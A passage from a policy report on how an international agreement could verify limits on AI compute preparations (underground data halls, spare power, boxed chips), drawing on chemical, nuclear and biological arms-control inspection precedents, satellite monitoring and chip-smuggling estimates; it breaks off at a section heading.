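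Choosing at random what to inspect works only if the host can't move things afterwards, so the team should choose at the last moment and watch the exits. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors check goods vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. This gap matters little for tonnes of chemicals but more for anything small and valuable. The host also decides how much of a covered item to reveal, so a stubborn government could argue at length over alternative proof.

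Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles found a way to check compliance while revealing less. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories, so the two sides settled for less access. At one Soviet plant that also made permitted missiles, American inspectors used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, both governments knew some violations might go undetected, but they judged the chance of detection high enough.

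Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a state may ask for managed access to keep weapons-related know-how from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. It may name the places in advance. The arrangements must still let the IAEA obtain "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The article doesn't list techniques, so the agency and the state have to work them out. At its rotor workshop, for instance, Ruritania might cover the tooling, from which a visitor could learn how to make rotors, and leave the finished tubes in view for counting.

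### American exemptions

The United States wanted more protection than managed access provides. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it had no duty to accept an Additional Protocol, but in 1998 it signed one to encourage other states to do so, and the agreement took effect in 2009. The text matches the IAEA's model protocol except for two additions. One excludes any activity, place or information of "direct national security significance", and the other gives the United States extra rights to manage access where it lets inspectors in. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the United States told the IAEA that it would use both fully and repeatedly.

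A Pentagon official, Mark Esper, told senators that the exclusion allowed the United States to turn inspectors away "anytime, anyplace". Susan Burk of the State Department answered that inspections would still show American support for the system (Arms Control Association, *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol*). Her argument is reasonable for a country that may lawfully have nuclear weapons, since inspectors have little to discover there. It would not apply to a compute agreement between two rivals, because each would need to verify the other. If both had such an exclusion, either could use it to keep inspectors out of the halls that worried its rival.

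The exemption from chemical inspections is harder to defend, because the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the United States no special status. The treaty lets a host use managed access to protect its security, but the host must still provide access. The U.S. Code's *National security exception*, however, lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The Senate also insisted that samples taken in the United States not leave the country for analysis. Other governments could cite either rule to justify their own restrictions.

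### Keeping business data private

Companies worry more about competitors than about bombers. Two sections of the U.S. Code, *Procedures for inspections* for chemical visits and *Procedures for complementary access* for nuclear ones, keep inspectors from seeing finances, prices, personnel files, patents and research data unless the treaty requires access. Inspectors can still see production and shipping figures. This division is sensible because an inspector checking a mass balance needs to know how many tonnes a plant sold, but not what the customer paid.

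Other rules govern what happens to information after a visit. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) barred staff from passing on commercial secrets except to colleagues who needed them for their work. The Additional Protocol requires the Board of Governors to approve and periodically review the confidentiality rules, including the procedure for dealing with breaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality with the same legal force as its main articles.

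An international inspectorate with strict rules could in principle remove most of the trade-off by telling a state's rival only whether the state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the inspectorate, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives governments reason to doubt it.

### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. In the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text.

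States would have declared their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites working with dangerous germs or toxins. A new organisation would have visited declared sites chosen at random, and made further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspected violation. The random visits were meant to encourage accurate declarations. They were less intrusive than chemical inspections, and the host would have had wide discretion over what to show.

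On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch violators, because germ weapons need only small amounts of ordinary equipment, which a state could keep at an undeclared site. He also argued that visits could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The US government also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.

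Supporters, including European governments, replied that the protocol didn't have to catch every violator to be useful. Declarations would give governments something to compare with their intelligence, and the threat of an investigation would make cheating riskier. Managed access, which Britain had tested in practice visits, would protect companies. Some critics added that American negotiators had helped weaken the measures that the US government now called too weak.

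The main American objections were that visits would miss violators and that they would expose secrets. Visits strong enough to catch violators would have exposed more secrets, but both objections could still be right. In the model's terms, the least inspection needed to catch violators (L) may be higher than the most a state will accept (H) for biology. A few living cells can grow into a large stock, so inspectors can't rely on a mass balance, and a search thorough enough to find a small hidden culture would take them through much of a company's research.

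In September 2001 the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects. In one, the Pentagon built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. The project supported Mahley's point that such plants are hard to detect. It also showed why other countries wanted declarations, since they could hardly have distinguished the project from preparation for a weapon from outside.

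That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members' conference adjourned for a year. The protocol talks never resumed, though members set up a working group in 2022 to look at verification again.

### When states mean to stay exposed

All these governments wanted to be as hard to attack as possible. Two states that had agreed to keep their AI projects vulnerable would have less reason to hide some things, most clearly the locations of their sites. A rival can't threaten a data center it can't find, so giving its coordinates would serve the agreement. Washington treated the use of Open Skies pictures for targeting as an abuse, but under such an agreement that use would be partly what the two sides intended.

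West Germany offers a rough precedent. In 1967 its officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. But Vaynman and Volpe report that they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. Being open to a rival made the country safer in one respect, though the inspections did not require it to make itself easier to bomb.

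Even states that wanted to remain vulnerable to attack would probably share a site's location more readily than its floor plan. A state might accept that a rival could destroy its data center in a crisis, yet refuse to show that rival which cooling pump to sabotage in peacetime. Detailed plans would make an easy, deniable attack more tempting while both sides were still keeping the agreement, which is the danger that H represents. The plans could also leak to a third country or a terrorist group outside the agreement. The same building may also hold hospital records or military logistics that neither side meant to put at risk.

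Revealing chip designs or model weights would help a rival catch up or pull ahead, but it wouldn't make any site more vulnerable. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has most of what the developer paid for. Inspectors don't need designs or weights to measure a roof or count processors, so a state could withhold both and still let them check compliance with a ban on hardening.

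This makes preparations easier to inspect than working data centers, because an empty hall contains no weights and a chip still in its box has never run a model. Inspection would mainly reveal the owner's expansion plans and the building's layout, which are sensitive but less valuable. The trade-off becomes severe again if the hall is next to something more secret, as Iraq's suspected weapons sites were. A government could deliberately build a hall beneath a military headquarters to keep inspectors out.

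## Could declarations and routine inspection cover AI compute preparations?

An inspector can measure an empty hall and count boxed chips without learning much about AI models. But routine inspectors visit only places that a state has declared, so an agreement on compute preparations would first have to specify which halls, power connections and chip stores a state must report. The chemical rules are a poor model because rules like them would leave out empty halls.

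### Why a trigger based on use would miss empty halls

Whether a chemical plant must be declared depends mostly on what it has made or used, or plans to make or use. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty to declare any site whose chips ran for more than a set number of hours.

Suppose a state finishes a hall inside a mountain, with a 30-megawatt (MW) power connection and room for about 30,000 H100-equivalents (one equals the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100). The state owes no declaration, because the hall has no chips and nothing has run there. Even after chips start running, the next annual report could be almost 15 months away, as with an unannounced run at a chemical plant.

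A declaration trigger based on the presence of chips would work better, but it would still not cover the data hall itself. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state must register any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, including broken or surplus chips. The register lists each group's location, the type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and the links between them. It doesn't include the building's construction or power supply, and a hall without chips has no entry.

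States would therefore have to declare capacity, stocks and plans, whether or not anything is running. Nuclear rules offer a precedent for each: the declaration of closed uranium mines, the inventory of Iran's centrifuge parts, and early notice of new facilities. Declaring plans would be especially valuable for underground halls, because excavation takes years and a rival would learn of it near the beginning.

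### What a state could declare

The thresholds in this table are illustrations, not proposals from any government. They are thresholds for reporting, and the limits themselves could be higher.

| Preparation | What the state declares | Report above | Who a much lower threshold would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground or reinforced halls | Floor area, thickness of cover, power connected or planned | 2,000 square metres with 5 MW | Car parks, metro stations, archives, mines |
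| Spare power and cooling | Megawatts of connection minus peak load | 10 MW spare | Hospitals, universities, small factories |
| Uninstalled AI chips | Number in H100-equivalents, serial numbers, intended site | 100 | Universities, dealers, repair stocks |
| Prefabricated modules | Number, megawatts each, location | 1 MW in total per owner | Phone companies, mines, hospitals |
| Standby contracts | Megawatts reserved, address, notice period | 5 MW | Banks, hospitals, small cloud firms |

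Floor area is easy to measure, but it is a bad threshold by itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the size of a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 2,000 square metres. An underground car park for about 80 cars is the same size. A rule based only on area would either cover thousands of car parks or need a threshold so high that it missed a very capable data hall. Adding a power requirement excludes nearly all the car parks. It also excludes halls that have no power yet, but in the hypothetical timetable at the start, these shortened breakout much less than halls with power and cooling.

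Spare power is harder to separate from ordinary business. A 10 MW supply can run about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size. An inspectorate could probably cover that many, although the number must have grown since. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000. Both estimates leave out smelters, chip factories, paper mills and other industries that draw power around the clock.

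Exempting cryptocurrency mines because they are not AI sites would create a loophole, since they already have the power connections that a new AI site might wait years for. The United States had 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. The declaration would need to include both a mine's total power connection and the unused part, because a busy mine may have no spare megawatts to count, but its owner could switch off the mining machines and free the whole supply.

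Chips are the easiest of the five to quantify. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents partly because few individuals own that many, and partly because 16 would take about two years to complete a training run of the size they want to ban. Chips still in their boxes can't train anything, so an agreement that limited only preparations could set a higher threshold.

A declaration could also test one of the innocent explanations for a stock of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips needs about 45 replacements a year. Another 5,000 chips in boxes would last over a century, so they are not spares. They might still be waiting for a building whose construction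 is late. The state could therefore declare where and when it plans to install each large stock, and repeated delays would be a reason to ask questions.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within months or years. This is a good reason for a company not to hoard chips, but it is less persuasive for a government that wants some computing to survive an attack, since old chips in a bunker are much better than none. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty's governing council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no state builds up a reserve for breakout.

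A prefabricated module without chips would not appear in a chip register either. One 12-metre container can hold 100 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so 100 containers would match the 2,000-square-metre hall. Many ordinary businesses buy one or two of these modules. If manufacturers also reported their sales, inspectors could check owners' declarations against those reports, much as nuclear inspectors use export reports on equipment.

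Standby contracts would be the least useful thing to declare. A standby contract is only a promise, which the parties can make informally, and a government doesn't need one to use a bunker it owns. In an emergency, it could also requisition a private bunker. Declarations might still reveal a pattern, such as one ministry reserving space at a dozen remote sites, but it would be unwise to base a limit on them.

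All five thresholds also need a rule against splitting. Without one, a state could dig ten halls of 1,900 square metres each and declare none of them. The draft agreement forbids states from splitting up groups of chips, or rotating them among sites, to stay under its threshold. A similar rule for halls could add together all the halls one owner builds within a certain distance of each other, although a state might then spread the halls among several owners.

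### Counting chips and watching them

Most published proposals concern data centers that already have chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-technology approach that governments could start soon. States would report where their AI data centers are and keep an up-to-date register that identifies and counts the chips. Inspectors would check in person that a random sample of the listed chips is present. If inspections are too infrequent to catch a state moving chips between visits, cameras and perimeter controls would provide continuous monitoring.

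They advise governments to concentrate on chips more than buildings, for three reasons. Only a small share of the world's data centers hold AI chips. Improvements in distributed training may let several distant sites work as one. And the chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so governments can track new chips from the start. This is sensible advice for a limit on training, but a ban on hardening applies to buildings. A rival could learn from a perfect chip register that no chips had moved yet, but not how quickly they could be moved.

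The draft agreement would make the register a treaty obligation. States would have 120 days to gather their chips into declared sites and submit the first register, and would then update it at least every 90 days. They would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

Gathering chips into fewer places would suit two states that wanted to stay vulnerable to each other, because concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable, as Scher and colleagues point out. But their draft does not require declared sites to be above ground, so a state could gather its chips inside a mountain and still comply.

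A 90-day update is more frequent than chemical declarations, which are yearly, but it would still be too slow in the worst case. In the made-up timetable, a state with a powered hall and a stock of chips needs three months to install them. It could submit an accurate register, start installing the next day, and be almost finished when the next register fell due. The 14 days' notice would help only if the state chose to give it, so inspectors would have to rely on cameras at the chip store for warning.

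Belfield wants less intrusive inspections that would cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring equipment inside them. This would protect trade secrets fairly well but miss preparations almost entirely, because an empty data hall has no racks to inspect and boxed chips aren't part of any cluster.

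The most promising remote check also doesn't work on boxed chips. It measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. The delay is used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server. Avellar and Grunewald note that this works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. In a warehouse, inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras and visits. The IAEA has long experience with these, and uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities.

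Declarations and routine inspections require no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centers would cost about the same as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less. He also notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Declaring the address of an empty data hall would ask less of states than these disclosures did.

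### Are chips like sarin or like phosgene?

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari are more doubtful about borrowing from arms control. Their June 2026 Uppsala University study, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that AI is a harder dual-use problem than chemistry because sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just check whether a substance is present.

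But an AI chip is more like thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical used to make both ink and mustard gas, or phosgene, which is on Schedule 3, than like sarin, which is on Schedule 1. The OPCW's industry inspectors mostly visit plants whose products, like AI chips, have lawful buyers.

The treaty's criteria help to choose between the two schedules. OPCW guidelines reserve Schedule 2 for chemicals that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities, while Schedule 3 allows for such production. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of some 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so chips resemble Schedule 3 chemicals in volume. They may still deserve Schedule 2 treatment, because a few thousand in the wrong place could matter. The choice would affect how many sites inspectors visit, because they visit a much larger share of Schedule 2 sites.

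Chemical inspectors handle dual use by checking quantities and relying mostly on paperwork for the purpose of each tonne. Inspectors of compute preparations could do the same. To check a limit on preparations, they would only need to know how many chips a state has, where the chips are, and what kind of building could house them. They would not have to judge whether a model is dangerous, which would be hard.

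Chips are easier to account for than chemicals in one way, because nobody consumes them. The sum is

chips at the start + chips received = chips shipped + chips destroyed + chips at the end.

Chips have no equivalent of the half-tonne that a chemical plant loses as waste, so a single missing serial number needs an explanation. But chips are harder to inspect in another way, because a chip that has spent a year in a bunker looks the same when it returns, whereas making a nerve agent may leave traces in a drain.

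The Uppsala study raises two further difficulties, pay and the pace of change. Arms control inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. Both problems are serious for an agency that examines models, but they matter less for one that checks halls, because the work takes surveyors, electricians and stock auditors, and buildings change slowly. The thresholds would still need updating. As chips improve, each megawatt supports more computing, so a fixed 10 MW limit would allow more computing each year.

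### Who should do the inspecting?

The study covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and relied on an institution's inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral agreements relied on an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. All ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national means of verification, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties.

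From this Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, organised like the OPCW, with three layers:

- A global monitoring network would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud services, and information that companies volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or a request from a member state, and would visit the most important sites routinely.
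- Unusual computing activity would automatically set off a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another.

The third layer deals well with the problem that the chemical treaty's challenge inspections have gone unused. But the design, like a trigger based on use, would detect preparations poorly, because an empty hall consumes almost no electricity, has no cloud customers and produces no computing anomaly. Of the four sources in the first layer, only the export data would reliably show chips that are still in their boxes. To detect preparations, the network would need different inputs, such as applications for grid connections, excavation permits and orders for large transformers.

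The treaty data also show only that groups of states choose institutions more often than pairs of states do, not that institutions inspect better. The percentages are consistent with 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms, which would make the 4.9 percent just three cases. Two rivals that wanted to keep each other's data centers exposed might reasonably follow the bilateral pattern and inspect each other.

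Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, a companion page, reports that institutional inspectors tended to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other tended to examine particular items more closely. An agreement on preparations would need some of both, because inspectors would have to examine items closely to count chips and have access to the wider area to check that a mountain has only the declared halls.

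### Forty declared sites, two of them false

A hypothetical case shows how many routine visits might be enough. A state declares 40 sites, including data halls, chip stores and places with spare power, and two of the declarations are false. One site reports a 10 MW connection but has equipment for 40 MW. The other lists 10,000 boxed chips, but the state has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere.

If the agreement copied the cap on chemical inspections, which is three plus 5 percent of the sites, the state would have to accept up to five visits a year. The sampling formula used earlier for chemical plants gives the chance that at least one randomly chosen visit is to a false site.

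| Visits in a year | Chance of reaching a false site |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 40 | 100% |

Five visits would probably miss both false sites, and a 90 percent chance of reaching at least one would take 27 visits. The chemical cap looks worse if breakout takes three months. Only one or two of the five visits are likely to fall within that time, so the chance of reaching a false site before it is too late is 5 to 10 percent.

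With only 40 sites, there is little reason to copy the cap. At the OPCW's 2024 average of 11 inspector days per visit, inspecting every site once a year would take 440 inspector days, about a fifth of what the OPCW used for industry inspections that year. A thorough survey of a data hall could well take longer than a chemical inspection, but two large states could manage even twice that total.

Once inspectors are at the right site, finding the discrepancy takes much less effort. At the chip store they could choose 22 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. With a tenth of the stock missing, the chance that at least one of the 22 is missing is

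1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 90 percent.

This test finds listed chips that are missing from the shelf. To find unlisted chips on the shelf, inspectors would have to choose boxes at random and check their numbers against the list.

A matching serial number does not prove that a chip is real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly sent servers illegally to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them, look for tampered labels, and make sure the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in secret key. Inspectors would have to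 unpack and connect boxed chips first, which is practical for 22 chips but not for 10,000.

### What a visit could settle

Inspectors could verify most of the facts in a declaration. They could count chips by sampling, and compare the ratings on transformers and switchgear with the declared megawatts and the electricity company's records. They could estimate roughly how much heat the cooling system could remove from the size of its pipes and pumps. At the false site with 40 MW of equipment, an electrical engineer would probably notice the problem within hours.

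Inspectors can also check construction, most easily before the walls are closed and the equipment is in. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that builders have not included hidden rooms for undeclared chips, much as nuclear inspectors check a facility's layout. The duty to declare plans would help inspectors as well as rivals, because inspectors could visit a hall while they could still see how thick the roof was and where the tunnels led.

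Visits would provide much less information about a hall that is not on the list, or about smuggled chips that never entered the register. They also could not establish intent. An inspector could report that a hall has had 30 MW and no tenant for four years, which would make a commercial explanation less believable, but a hall built by a business that misjudged demand would look the same.

For that reason, the limits should not contain exceptions based on purpose. The Soviet Union used such an exception to defend the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years. An agreement that allowed reinforced halls "for commercial use" would invite the same argument about every hall. If the agreement instead limited total megawatts underground, regardless of owner, the two governments would only have to check a number.

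## Could short-notice access or overflight find undeclared preparations?

Routine inspectors never visit a data hall or chip storage site that a state has left off its declaration. To find one, a rival would need a clue about where to look, and then a way to get inside before the chips were running. Satellites give good clues about large building projects, but trade records and the people who handled the chips are better sources for finding boxed chips.

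*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Satellite images and customs data need little or none, site inspections need the state's permission, and chip tracking needs rules about the hardware. Researchers have since tried several of these methods on real data centers and smuggling.

### What satellites can see of a data center

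Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three outward signs: cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A factory may have any one of these, but all three together usually indicate a data center.

The cooling equipment also helps analysts estimate how much computing is inside. They count the units and fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate

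power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat.

At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times out of five, so a site estimated at 10 MW probably has between 7 and 14. That is accurate enough to tell a data hall from a warehouse, but too rough to enforce a precise limit. The analysts made a larger error at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

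The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other sources to put a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's database began with 13 sites in the United States, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and had grown to 86 by September 2026. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

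We can infer little from this figure about the chance of finding a hidden site, because most of the owners were not hiding theirs. Epoch usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. In Mississippi, for example, news reports had placed some Amazon data centers in Madison County. Analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. A government with its own satellites and spies could search more thoroughly, but it would be looking for sites that another government had tried to hide.

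Small sites are also harder to find. Epoch says it may miss many data centers below 100 MW, and the hardened halls in the earlier examples need only 10 to 30 MW. A single building of Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

Satellites pass over often enough to follow construction. SynMax, which sells data on the industry, photographs 886 campuses every week, according to its *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*. The sites Epoch tracks take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports. A rival could therefore miss several weeks of pictures and still see a large project long before it opened.

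### Why an empty hall and a box of chips give so little away

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. A full 10-megawatt hall gives off as much heat as 5,000 electric room heaters. If an empty hall uses 50 kilowatts for lights, pumps and ventilation, it gives off as much as 25 heaters. An infrared camera or an electricity meter would therefore show little difference between an empty hall and an ordinary building.

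An empty hall can still have visible cooling equipment. Even an underground data center has to release its heat through vents, cooling towers or a water supply. If the state has already installed these, a satellite can photograph them before they are used. Waiting to install them makes the hall harder to notice but slower to bring into use.

Excavation leaves a larger mark. Digging a hall 6 metres high with a floor area of 2,000 square metres, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, would mean removing 12,000 cubic metres of rock. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so this would fill about 1,500 trucks carrying 12 cubic metres each, not counting rock from the access tunnel. Using an old mine or bunker would avoid most of this work.

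The chips themselves are much less conspicuous. If each server holds eight H100s, each boxed server fills a pallet, and a truck carries 26 pallets, then 10,000 chips fit in about 48 truckloads. They can be stored in any dry warehouse, without power or cooling.

| Preparation | What a satellite or aircraft might see | What else looks like that |
|---|---|---|
| Underground hall | Rock heap, tunnel entrance, new road | Mine, metro line, car park |
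| Spare power and cooling | Substation, generators, cooling units | Factory, cryptocurrency mine |
| Prefabricated modules | Containers with cooling units, if outdoors | Equipment for a phone company or mine |
| Uninstalled chips | Delivery trucks | Any warehouse |
| Standby contracts | Nothing | |

Aircraft would add little to this list. An infrared scanner could show whether cooling equipment was warm, but inspectors would still need to know where to fly, and no aerial camera can see through a warehouse roof.

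### What could replace the uranium particle?

An unused chip leaves no trace like the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors collect. The nearest substitute is its paperwork, because each chip ships from the factory with a serial number and should be accounted for.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check this chain of custody by confirming the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. People who own only a few chips might be exempt. Chips already in use would be harder to check, because their locations and owners would have to be established retroactively.

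The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows what such a check can reveal. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's own count at the company's sites was about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 may have an innocent explanation. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. It also reports that Megaspeed had blocked some attempts at inspection. The Justice Department is investigating.

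A missing chip is also a less informative clue than a uranium particle. The IAEA learned from a particle found at Turquzabad that someone had handled uranium there. An inspector who finds a serial number missing learns that a chip has left its place, but not where it went.

Customs records can narrow the search to a country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Clerical errors probably explain most of the mismatches in the OPCW's chemical trade figures, but they are less likely to explain a gap this large. Customs data can't reveal chips that a state makes at home, so an agreement would also need production records from Chinese factories.

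Buyers also leave records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. One is direct purchase by universities and research institutions, though a ministry stocking a secret site would presumably be more careful than they are about what it published.

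For data halls, the most useful records concern power. American permits for backup generators often give the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints. Grid operators also know who has asked for a large connection. But local rules on publishing permits vary, some projects with permits never start construction, and a site with its own power plant can run without the grid for a time. In a state that keeps such records secret, a rival would need spies or a treaty right to see them.

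### How many chips are already unaccounted for?

Huang said at the Senate hearing, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The total is unknown, but Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing and a third of China's.

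Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which are reasonably close. The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and fraud, but it allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent.

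Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, and researchers at CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on the CNAS work. The market evidence behind that work was patchy. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were truthful.

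The width of the range matters more for a treaty than the median. The high and low figures differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 130 halls of 10,000 each. Inspectors trying to balance a chip register would not know the opening stock, and a state could leave smuggled chips off the register without creating a discrepancy in any official record.

The smuggling record is an imperfect guide to how well a treaty would work. American officials have been pursuing private traders abroad, and selling the chips isn't illegal in China. Under an agreement, China itself would have to declare the chips, and it might do so if it weren't punished for how they had arrived. China would also worry about undeclared chips in the United States, which has 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022. Smuggling estimates wouldn't help China judge whether some of those chips were hidden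 in an American bunker.

### Checking where a chip is

GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls, and they are easy to fake. The leading alternative is to time a chip's answer to a trusted server, as described earlier. Nothing travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such an answer to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

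Remote checks of chip location are useful against smuggling but poorly suited to a ban on hardening, because a circle 1,500 kilometres across, or even 50, can contain both a permitted building and a forbidden tunnel. Boxed chips can't respond to the checks, but a missing response could still be a clue when chips move from a working data center to a hidden one. If 10,000 chips that had responded every day stopped at once, a rival would know within a day that something had changed, though the cause might be a power failure.

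In September 2026, researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, compared the available methods and found that only these timed messages and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the messages did. But CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* warns that the messages have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

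Someone with physical access to the chip might extract the secret key that proves its identity and use it elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method was up to 100 percent accurate, but only in small tests.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research suggesting that a software update to add location verification to existing chips could cost less than a million dollars to roll out. The American chip industry's trade group called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

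The Chip Security Act is a bill that would require exporters to equip advanced chips with some way of detecting illegal diversion. In mid-November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill, with the final text due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections, but objects that an owner could clear a site before an expected visit. The bill also applies only to exports, so it would give China no information about chips inside the United States, and Washington none about chips that China makes itself.

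### People who know

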